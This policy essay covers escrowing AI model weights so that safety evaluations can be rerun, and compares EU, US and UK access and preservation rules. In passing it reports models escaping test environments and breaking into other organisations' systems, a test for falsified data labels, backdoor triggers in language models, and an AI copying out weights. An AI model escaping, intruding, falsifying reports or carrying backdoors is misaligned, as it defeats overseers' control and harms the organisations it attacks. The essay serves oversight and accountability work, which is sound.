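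Access to escrowed snapshots may be more urgent after an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Attackers might have corrupted its training data or the documents it searches, or a model update might have changed its behaviour. If the snapshots from before and after the update were in escrow, investigators could test both on the same recorded conversations. If only the newer one recommended the product, the update would be the most likely cause.

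A regulator could also order the deposit opened, where the law allows it. Opening it on a fixed date is less suitable if that means publishing the weights, since nobody can know in advance whether that will be safe. A fixed date would work better for a routine check. Each year, the holder could pick a tenth of its deposits at random and rerun one published test on each. This would show whether those snapshots still run, and the developer couldn't choose which results were checked.

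Developers may refuse to deposit anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a response to secrecy that needs no new legal powers. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to sort safety claims into three groups. Authors would publish the evidence for a claim where that is safe. Where it isn't, approved reviewers would examine the evidence confidentially. If that is impossible too, the authors could still describe the result, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Readers could similarly give less weight to a result in a system card if the developer won't let anyone outside repeat the test.

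### Where the rerun happens and how long the deposit lasts

When someone asks for a rerun, the holder should load the weights onto computers it controls, run the agreed test and release only the scores and answers that are safe to share, not the weights. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a network of secure review sites for confidential evidence, and a holder without its own processors could use one of those. The test could also run on the developer's computers, provided the institute supervises the run and checks the hash first.

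The two retention periods that the laws set for documents could also apply to weights. Ku and Siddiqui report a median of 16.45 months between release and retirement for 22 models from three providers. If Heron, released in March 2026, is available for about that long, it will be retired in July 2027. California's rule, which covers the time a model is available plus five years, would then keep the deposit until July 2032. A rule of ten years from release would keep it until March 2036. Five years after retirement is probably enough for most disputes, with an extension if one is still open. A longer period would add little to the storage bill, but it would give thieves more time to steal the weights and make the old software harder to run.

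### What escrow would cost

A model with a trillion weights takes up

10¹² × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes,

depending on the precision. At the two cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier for Heron, 2 terabytes cost $480 a year. *Proof of retention*, another LessWrong post, gives a similar estimate of a few hundred dollars a year for a model of several terabytes, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backup copies. That is well under a thousandth of what it costs to train such a model.

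Running the model is more expensive. At two bytes per weight, it needs at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and perhaps 32 to leave room for the calculations. At $2 an hour each, 32 processors would cost $15,360 for a ten-day rerun. Two weeks of an engineer's time might add $10,000.

The largest cost is likely to be the holder's permanent staff and secure premises. Let *S* be the yearly cost of storage, *F* the holder's fixed costs, *N* the number of deposits, *r* the average number of reruns per deposit each year and *c* the cost of one rerun. Each deposit then costs

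S + F/N + rc

a year. Suppose the holder spends $1 million a year on staff and security, has 50 deposits with two copies of each, and reruns one in five of them every year. With the cost of a rerun rounded to $25,000, the total is

$960 + $20,000 + 0.2 × $25,000 = $25,960.

Storage accounts for less than 4 per cent of this cost. With only five deposits, the cost of each would rise to about $206,000, so it makes sense for developers to share a holder. All these figures except the storage estimate are invented, and protection against a hostile government's spies could cost far more. Developers can afford $26,000 for a leading model, but a university that releases a small one probably can't. Limiting the duty to models whose developers make important safety claims would avoid that problem.

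### Deposits in other fields

Several industries already store materials in case of a dispute. Some US states require manufacturers of voting machines to place their source code in escrow, and drug companies keep samples from each batch of medicine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) argues that journals should require exact model versions, just as clinical studies must report drug lot numbers.

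An expert can learn a lot by reading source code, but has to run a model to find out how often it refuses requests. In this way a snapshot is more like a drug sample, which a laboratory tests directly. But testing uses up the drug sample, and a thief who steals one gets only a few pills, while a thief who steals a snapshot can make any number of copies.

Libraries have long experience of keeping material permanently. Under the National Library of Wales' *Joint Collecting Framework for Legal Deposit 2023-2030*, the legal deposit libraries of the UK and Ireland collect printed and digital publications and make them available to readers. Publishers have already released these works, whereas the developer of a closed model wants to keep its weights secret.

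New York's rules on standardised tests are a better guide to depositing the test itself. For one group of graduate admission tests, the law published by the New York State Senate requires testing agencies to file the questions, accepted answers and scoring rules with a state commissioner every three, five or eight years, depending on how many people take the test. A similar rule could require more frequent deposits for widely used models. The comparison doesn't extend to the weights. They correspond to the test-takers, whom the commissioner doesn't need in order to check an exam's scoring.

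### Theft of the second copy

Escrow creates a new place from which someone could steal the model. A thief wouldn't need the helpful-only version to cause harm, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safety training at little cost, as MIRI's *NTIA response* (2024) notes, and the developer can't monitor what they do. Attackers might also use an older model without safeguards to get past the safeguards of a more capable successor, as Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson warn in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024).

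Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, questions whether developers should always keep the weights, even in-house. He imagines a company discovering, some time after release, that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, since a criminal might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. A reader replied that the company could store such a model offline in a high-security facility, let researchers study it there for a limited time and then delete it.

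That seems a reasonable compromise for an exceptionally dangerous model, and a deposit agreement should allow for it. For most retired models, encryption, offline storage and split keys would make theft much harder, and a stolen copy would lose value as better models came out. The weights are most exposed during a rerun, when the computer has to decrypt them. Secure hardware can help, though *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* cautions that it is unclear how well such hardware would stop an auditor who tried to take the weights. Helpful-only versions of leading models should therefore probably stay on the developer's premises, with an outside institute holding part of the key.

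### Software, secrets and substitution

The developer should deposit the serving software along with everything it depends on, and record which processors it used, so that the holder can delay the point at which the old software stops running. ReplayAudit specifies a compatible processor and software environment for repeating its own audits, although the study is recent. The developer should also include a reference sample of the model's answers. When the original hardware is no longer available, the holder can move the model to newer machines and compare its answers with the sample. Small rounding differences will remain, so the rerun may not be exact, but it can still distinguish a refusal rate of 92 per cent from one of 81 per cent.

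Trade secrets are a more serious concern for developers, because a model's size and structure can be valuable to competitors. Encryption hides these from the holder during storage. For the rerun, the staff who load the model would need confidentiality agreements and a ban on working for competitors for some time afterwards. ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, lets a developer be audited without handing over its weights or data. The developer publishes commitments to both, then answers each audit question with a zero-knowledge proof. This keeps the weights secret but not the architecture. It doesn't replace an archive, because the developer must still have the weights and be willing to compute the proofs.

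A developer could also deposit a better-behaved model than the one it tested. For a released snapshot, the holder can largely prevent this by taking the deposit on release day, checking the file against the hash in the system card, and comparing the model's answers with those from the public API. An unreleased version has no public API to compare with, so an auditor has to record the hash at the time of the evaluation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests storing a certificate of the evaluated system in a public audit registry. The holder could then check the deposit against that certificate. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how a developer can prove that it has private weights that achieve a published score. This would connect the score to particular weights without an auditor, but such proofs are still too slow for large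 models.

### A published hash and a duty to keep the weights

In a cheaper option, the weights never leave the developer, which publishes a hash on release day and accepts a duty to keep the file. With *proof of retention*, the developer also registers a fingerprint of the file and periodically posts a short mathematical proof that it still has the whole file. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the contents.

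Many such schemes work by testing randomly chosen pieces. If the developer has lost a share *f* of the file and has to answer for *k* random pieces, the chance of discovering the loss is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of the pieces are missing, checking 460 pieces is enough to detect the loss 99 per cent of the time. The developer must not be able to predict which pieces will be checked, or it could keep only those.

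*Proof of retention* acknowledges that a developer could register a file full of zeros and keep it, so an auditor has to confirm at the start that the file is the real model. The post calls this approach strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copies. That is right about theft, but a proof that the developer still has the weights doesn't help the student if the developer refuses to run them.

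| | Hash and duty to keep the weights | Escrow with an outside holder |
|---|---|---|
| New copies to protect | None | At least one |
| Evidence that the file still exists | Regular proofs | The holder's own checks |
| Rerun if the developer refuses | Only if someone can compel it | Yes, under the agreed conditions |
| Rerun if the developer closes | Uncertain | Yes, if the agreement covers it |
| Yearly cost for a trillion weights | A few hundred dollars, plus the audit | About $26,000 in the example |

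A third proposal avoids storing the large model. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) would have developers release small relatives of their closed models for researchers to study. Some findings carry over from one model to another. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers removed a backdoor from a model with half a billion weights and transferred the correction to two larger ones. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to less than 5. But researchers couldn't use a small Heron to check whether the original refused 92 per cent of the requests. Even a replacement that a provider recommends can behave quite differently. When Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with the replacement suggested by the host, Groq, the usual decision changed in 19 of 50 cases, though the two models also ran with different settings.

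The hash and the duty to keep the weights would be a good minimum for every snapshot in a system card. Escrow is worth its higher cost for released models whose safety claims matter to many people, especially if the developer has refused reasonable requests before or may not stay in business for long.

### If the developer goes bankrupt

Even Anthropic's promise to keep old weights lasts only as long as the company exists. If a developer goes bankrupt, its weights can be sold to pay its debts. The buyer might keep them secret, delete older versions to save trouble, or not know how to run them. If nobody pays the storage bill before the sale, the cloud company may delete the files.

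An escrow agreement can guard against much of this. It should give the holder a lasting right to keep its copy and rerun evaluations on it, whoever buys the company, but no right to sell the model or offer it to customers. The developer should deposit the snapshot at release, because courts can reverse some transfers that a company makes shortly before it fails. US bankruptcy law protects certain licensees of intellectual property when a bankrupt company abandons its contracts. Before the parties sign the agreement, lawyers should settle whether that protection would cover a holder of model weights.

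The developer should also pay for storage in advance. Storing two copies of a trillion-weight model for ten years costs $9,600, which is easy to collect on the first day. The holder's staff and any reruns need a separate fund, perhaps one that all depositors pay into, so that if one developer fails, the others cover its share. The failed developer's engineers will leave quickly once their salaries stop, and money can't replace their knowledge of how the model worked. The holder should therefore run every deposit once at the beginning, while those engineers are still there to explain the problem if the model doesn't start.

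## Access rights of regulators and auditors

A regulator may be able to demand a snapshot from an unwilling developer, and an auditor may get one under a law or a contract. An escrow holder, by contrast, gets one because the developer agreed to deposit it.

Suppose a regulator doubts Heron's highest cyberattack score, 61 tasks out of 100. That score came from the helpful-only snapshot of February 9, which had no training to refuse harmful requests. To check it, the regulator needs the right to test a version that the developer never released to the public. The weights must also still exist, so it matters whether anyone could have ordered the developer to keep them. Somebody other than the developer should run the test. The student, who has no special rights, benefits only if the regulator is allowed to publish the result.

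### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, a category that includes GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information. It could ask Heron's developer which snapshot produced each figure in the system card, what the hash of its weights is, and which filters were on during the test. If the answers were truthful, the AI Office, at least, would usually know which snapshot a result describes.

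Article 92 covers access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult a board of the member states. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state the reasons for it, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

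Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine for denying access is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for the other offences. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, also reads the article this way, but Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum for denying access at 1 per cent of annual turnover.

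### Weights, hosting and employee-level access

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, fills in the details. Under its Article 2, access can include

- the API and the developer's internal systems
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
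- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running.

Access can extend to everything the developer's employees can reach, and the regulation doesn't set that as the limit. It therefore covers white-box access, the highest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, and some of it goes beyond that level. With access to the hosting infrastructure, the AI Office could look up which snapshot `heron` pointed to in June. It could also hash the weights on the machines that answer requests and compare the result with a hash of the file from March. An outsider would need attestation to learn the same things.

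The Commission's decision has to specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, which can determine whether a rerun is practical. Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra for falsified data labels took 10,000 runs. If each run lasts a minute, the test takes about a week when the developer allows one run at a time, and a little over eight hours when it allows 20. Developers also have to ensure that no technical or other constraints materially impede the evaluation.

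The Commission can require the developer to disable logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Without these logs, it is much harder for the developer to train on the test questions or give the evaluators' account special treatment.

The AI Office can run the tests itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. But METR, Apollo and other experienced evaluators regularly work under agreements with developers, so the people best able to repeat a test may find it hardest to show that they are independent. The developer can object to an expert, but the regulation gives it no veto.

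Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds, and the experts have to keep sensitive information confidential. The AI Office could therefore discover that Heron's score of 61 was wrong and make the developer correct its risk assessment without the student finding out.

### Dialogue before formal powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". In these meetings, AI Office staff and developers discuss how the developers assess and reduce risks. The AI Office planned to continue and perhaps intensify the dialogues after August 2026, and to use its formal powers where they weren't enough.

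There is a good case for dialogue with developers. An engineer can probably explain in ten minutes which snapshot a table describes, while a formal request may take lawyers weeks to answer. The AI Office is also short of staff, with only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the staff supervising general-purpose models should grow to at least 160 by 2030. However, the developer largely chooses what to show in a dialogue, and nobody who isn't part of it can check the developer's answers.

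The AI Office quickly began using its formal power to request information, but not its other formal powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, 2026. According to Cornelißen, they went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

The AI Office later turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments over the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the requests under the new rules covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *The EU AI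 Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response.

There is no sign that the Commission has used Article 92. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson on December 6, 2026, who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing the replies. This is good evidence that the Commission hasn't used Article 92 with those two companies, but weaker evidence for other developers, because an access request need not be public. Formal proceedings against the two could open in December or January, but the regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings.

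The EU has tested some restricted models, but it had to negotiate for access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Claude Mythos 5 in September after what a spokesperson called "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had promised Mythos 5 three months earlier, and by the time ENISA received it, a newer version existed, 5.1, which the agency could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). An access decision under Article 92 could have named the version and set a deadline.

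### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Many leading developers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers usually show that they meet their duties under the Act by following the Code. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed.

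Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter describes what internal and external evaluators need. Where appropriate for the test, they should be able to see the model's internal activity and word probabilities, train the model further, and use the version with the fewest safeguards. This condition gives the developer considerable discretion, because it can argue that a particular test doesn't need a particular kind of access. Evaluators should also get the system prompt, relevant information about the training data, earlier results and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days.

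Developers that sign also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable.

A separate part of the Code, Measure 3.5, applies after release. Developers should give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, those versions' chains of thought, and the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Developers normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

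A university laboratory that qualified could use this measure to test a helpful-only version of Heron, which no public API would allow. It might not get the February 9 snapshot, because a helpful-only version made from the final model would also satisfy the Code. The measure does not cover the early snapshot of February 12. It most likely does not cover versions that the developer has retired either, since it applies to models on the market.

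### Whether "the model concerned" includes an unreleased checkpoint

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". It doesn't specify whether that means only the released snapshot or also earlier versions.

The narrow reading relies on the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Another provision exempts research, testing and development before release. On this reading, the February 9 snapshot was a development model that never reached the market, and the AI Office has no right to it.

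On the broad reading, the snapshot is one version of a model that reached the market. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support this reading. They count everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run, before and after release, as part of the same model's life. Both branches of Heron began from one pretraining run, so they would be one model. The Code also supports this reading, because it asks developers to describe in their reports to the AI Office the versions they use as well as those they offer on the market. Under Regulation 2026/1755, developers must give the Commission access to every element of the model it needs for the evaluation.

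The broad reading seems better for versions of a released model. The developer relied on the February 9 snapshot to show that it had assessed Heron's risks, and the AI Office can't properly check that assessment without access to that snapshot. But neither the guidelines nor a voluntary code can extend the Act, and no court has decided the question. The AI Office could make a dispute less likely by asking only for `heron-0310` and the versions whose results the developer had reported, rather than all thirty checkpoints.

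It would have a much weaker claim to a model from a new pretraining run that the developer had never released in any form. After the summer's incidents, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, who argued that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that calling an escape a form of deployment is "a bit of a stretch". It also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who replied that the Act becomes enforceable when a model gets out and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

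The official also said that the Commission wouldn't enforce the rules in the testing phase. If the Commission holds to that, it won't use Article 92 to rerun tests on a model that is dangerous in a test but never escapes or goes on sale.

Even for released models, it can be unclear which versions have reached the EU market. Cornelißen reports that after the incidents, the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU. The definition depends on whether a version has reached that market, so outsiders can't easily tell which versions the AI Office could demand.

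Retired models raise less of a legal problem, because they did reach the market and Article 92 doesn't require them to still be on it. When they are retired may matter more. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into line with the Act, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were released before that date, and OpenAI plans to withdraw them from its API on January 14, 2027, 200 days before the deadline. The AI Office could perhaps still investigate their systemic risks, but it would have few duties to check the models against.

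### Rules that keep documents but not weights

None of these regimes clearly requires a developer to keep the weights of a snapshot it evaluated. Under the Code, developers should keep their documentation for ten years after a model's release. If Heron's developer fully complied with the Code, an investigator in 2035 could read exactly how the test worked and which snapshot it used, but the snapshot itself might no longer exist.

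The Commission has some indirect ways to preserve weights. For example, a developer that deletes a named snapshot after receiving a request for access to it risks a fine for failing to provide access. This does not protect snapshots deleted before the request arrives.

Regulation 2026/1755 also allows urgent interim measures against a developer. The example it gives is keeping a model off the market, but the wording is open enough that the Commission might try to order a developer to preserve the weights. The Commission would need preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, which a disputed refusal rate is unlikely to show.

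The most promising route may be for the Commission to negotiate commitments with developers. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding, much as it does in competition cases. A developer under investigation could promise to keep every snapshot used for its published safety results for five years after retiring it. This would cost the developer very little, and the Commission could ask the next developer for the same commitment.

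The speed of an investigation also matters, because public access to a model can end before the investigation does. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and in early December the Commission was still reading answers to its questions. An investigation at that pace would take more than twice as long as the 63 days that Gemini 4 Argon was publicly available.

American regulators have more experience ordering companies to delete models than to keep them. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A company that expects a lawsuit in a US court has to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge might well count model weights as evidence. This duty depends on somebody having a case to bring, so it wouldn't cover ordinary doubts about a system card.

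### The Grok investigations

The Grok scandal illustrates the difficulty of investigating a model when nobody has preserved the version in question. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. X restricted image generation to paying customers on January 9, but this left Grok's separate app and website largely unaffected. X announced further limits about a week later.

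On January 8, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. On January 26, the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

By then, a regulator that sent the December prompts to Grok would have been testing a different system. If Grok refused, the cause might be new weights, a new filter, a changed system prompt or the type of account. The regulator would learn that the remedy worked on that prompt, but not which version had produced the images or whether X and xAI should have noticed the fault in their own tests.

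X was right to change the system quickly, but the change also removed the best evidence from public view. Other companies will face the same conflict, and they can resolve it by saving the snapshot, filters and system prompt just before they install the fix. The Commission's order may have achieved some of this, since it covered "data" as well as documents, and a broad interpretation of "data" would include the weights. An order that named the weights and filters would make it clear that both were covered.

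Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to test its systems and let Ofcom watch remotely in real time. Such a test uses the system that exists that day, so the company would need to restore the December version before Ofcom could watch a test of it.

### Reports and audits in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state information about models but no right to test them. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which can include unreleased models. Developers may redact trade secrets and other sensitive details from what they publish, but they have to describe and justify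 the redactions. They also have to keep the unredacted documents for five years, but this duty doesn't cover the models themselves.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for such reports. An earlier version of the New York bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure, but not to keep the model snapshots they tested. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

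Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Auditors can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework mostly from records and interviews. If they also picked three results from the system card at random and reran them on the original snapshots, they could find errors that the records don't show. Developers who expect such checks would have a reason to keep their snapshots from 2027 onwards.

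The federal government relies on agreements with developers. CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, continues an arrangement that began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide major new models before and after release. CAISI's staff run the tests themselves, which is an advantage over the state laws. But the centre can't compel a developer to take part, to supply a particular checkpoint or to keep one.

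In September 2026, several large developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know the standards they are supposed to apply. A standard that required each company to keep a list of evaluated snapshots, with hashes, would give auditors something definite to check.

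The FTC can also demand documents and testimony from companies it investigates. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The FTC could use such demands to learn which snapshot was involved in an incident, but documents and testimony are a poor substitute for testing the snapshot.

### Voluntary access in the UK

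The UK's AI Security Institute probably has more experience testing unreleased models than any other public body, but it has no legal right to access them. It publishes some of its findings.

Voluntary access has worked well partly because developers may share more with an institute that can't fine them, and because the two sides can arrange a test in days without legal argument. But AISI could not insist on access when Anthropic reportedly left it out of the tests before the release of Mythos 5.1, and it could not insist on a rerun either. AISI can ask for an old checkpoint, and it probably has a good relationship with the people who decide, but they are least likely to agree when the result might embarrass the developer.

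The EU is in the opposite position, with a strong legal power but little practice using it. AISI's experience would help the AI Office, and developers that know about Article 92 may be more willing to agree to voluntary tests.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes this as embedded evaluation, in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period.

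Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six METR staff members had such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

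With an employee's access, these evaluators could open the internal record of a test, find out which snapshot produced the published score, and perhaps send that snapshot a few requests the same day. No earlier arrangement allowed this, and the OpenAI evaluators can do it only if it falls within their agreed scope. Even with this access, evaluators can't use a snapshot that the company has deleted.

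Redactions can change the impression a report gives. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It tentatively agreed, but examples redacted from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR disclosed this, which is much better than saying nothing, but readers still can't judge the examples themselves.

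The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. Its questions include whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, on what grounds a company may remove material from a report or delay it, and whether reports should state if the missing material affects their conclusions. Reports on reruns clearly should state this, because an evaluator who may not publish a score can usually still say whether the score in the system card is correct.

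### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Unreleased versions | Retired versions | Weights | Power to compel preservation | Who runs the tests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 92 | Probably, if they belong to a released model | Probably, if they still exist | Yes | Indirect at best | The AI Office or its experts | No duty to publish |
| EU Code of Practice | Some, including helpful-only versions | Probably not | Not required | Documents only, for ten years | The developer and outside evaluators | Evaluators may publish, usually within 30 business days |
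| California's SB 53 | Only in reports | No access | No | Documents only; uncut texts for five years | The developer | By the developer, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | No right to test | No access | No | No rule for weights | The developer | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Unclear until audits begin in 2028 | Unclear | Unclear | No rule for weights | Independent auditors check the developer | Unclear |
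| CAISI | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No | CAISI | By agreement |
| White House accord | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No; voluntary | Outside auditors check the developer | Unclear |
| UK AISI | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No | AISI | Some findings |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, much as for employees | If Anthropic has kept them | Depends on employees' own access | No | METR | By METR, with narrow redactions |
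| Evaluators at OpenAI | Within the agreed scope | Within the agreed scope | Within the agreed scope | No | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | By the evaluators; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

The broadest rights of access belong to the AI Office, which hasn't used them, and to a handful of evaluators whose access depends on the companies. The provisions in the preservation column are the weakest. Legislators could strengthen them without giving anybody new access, by extending the existing duties to keep documents so that they also cover the weights those documents describe. Uuk summarises a related open letter to the EU's leaders from November, whose signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about evaluation results, because the strictest duties currently depend on what developers declare about themselves. Verifying those claims requires the snapshots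 as well as staff.

### Objections to wide access

Meta refused to sign the Code when it came out in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint is fair for some of the Code's details on access, which the Act doesn't contain. It is weaker against Article 92, which binds Meta whether it signs or not. Staying outside the Code may bring more scrutiny, since Christoph notes that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information.

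Google signed, but warned that requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. An evaluator with an employee's access could learn a great deal about how a company trains its models, and would still know it after promising confidentiality. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. To check whether `heron-0310` refuses 92 per cent of harmful requests, the AI Office needs an API, the right snapshot and a way to switch off the filter. It doesn't need the training code, and the developer would have good grounds to object if it asked for everything.

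Security is the hardest objection to answer, particularly when the Commission requires the developer to disable logging. Companies use logs to detect when someone is copying weights or using a stolen account, so disabling them would help a spy. The Commission responds that it can require this only as far as the evaluation needs it. A better arrangement would keep a log but deny the developer access to it. The AI Office could hold the log in encrypted form and open it jointly with the developer if either side suspected a theft. The developer could also continue to monitor the total amount of data leaving its network, which would reveal an attempt to copy hundreds of gigabytes without exposing the test questions.

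Developers could also object that a right to unreleased checkpoints would discourage careful testing. If a regulator might obtain any snapshot that a company tests, the company's lawyers might prefer fewer tests and fewer records. This is plausible for informal experiments, and it is a reason to limit the right to snapshots used to produce results that the developer has published or reported. A company that runs fewer tests of that kind will have trouble showing that it met its duty to evaluate the model.

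Dealing with many authorities also burdens developers. Heron's developer might have to satisfy the AI Office, CAISI, AISI, an Illinois auditor and its own embedded evaluators, each with different forms and security rules, and each wanting several weeks with the model. The authorities could reduce this burden by accepting one another's work. If the developer lets one of them supervise the rerun and confirm the snapshot's hash, the others could rely on the result and run a different test instead.
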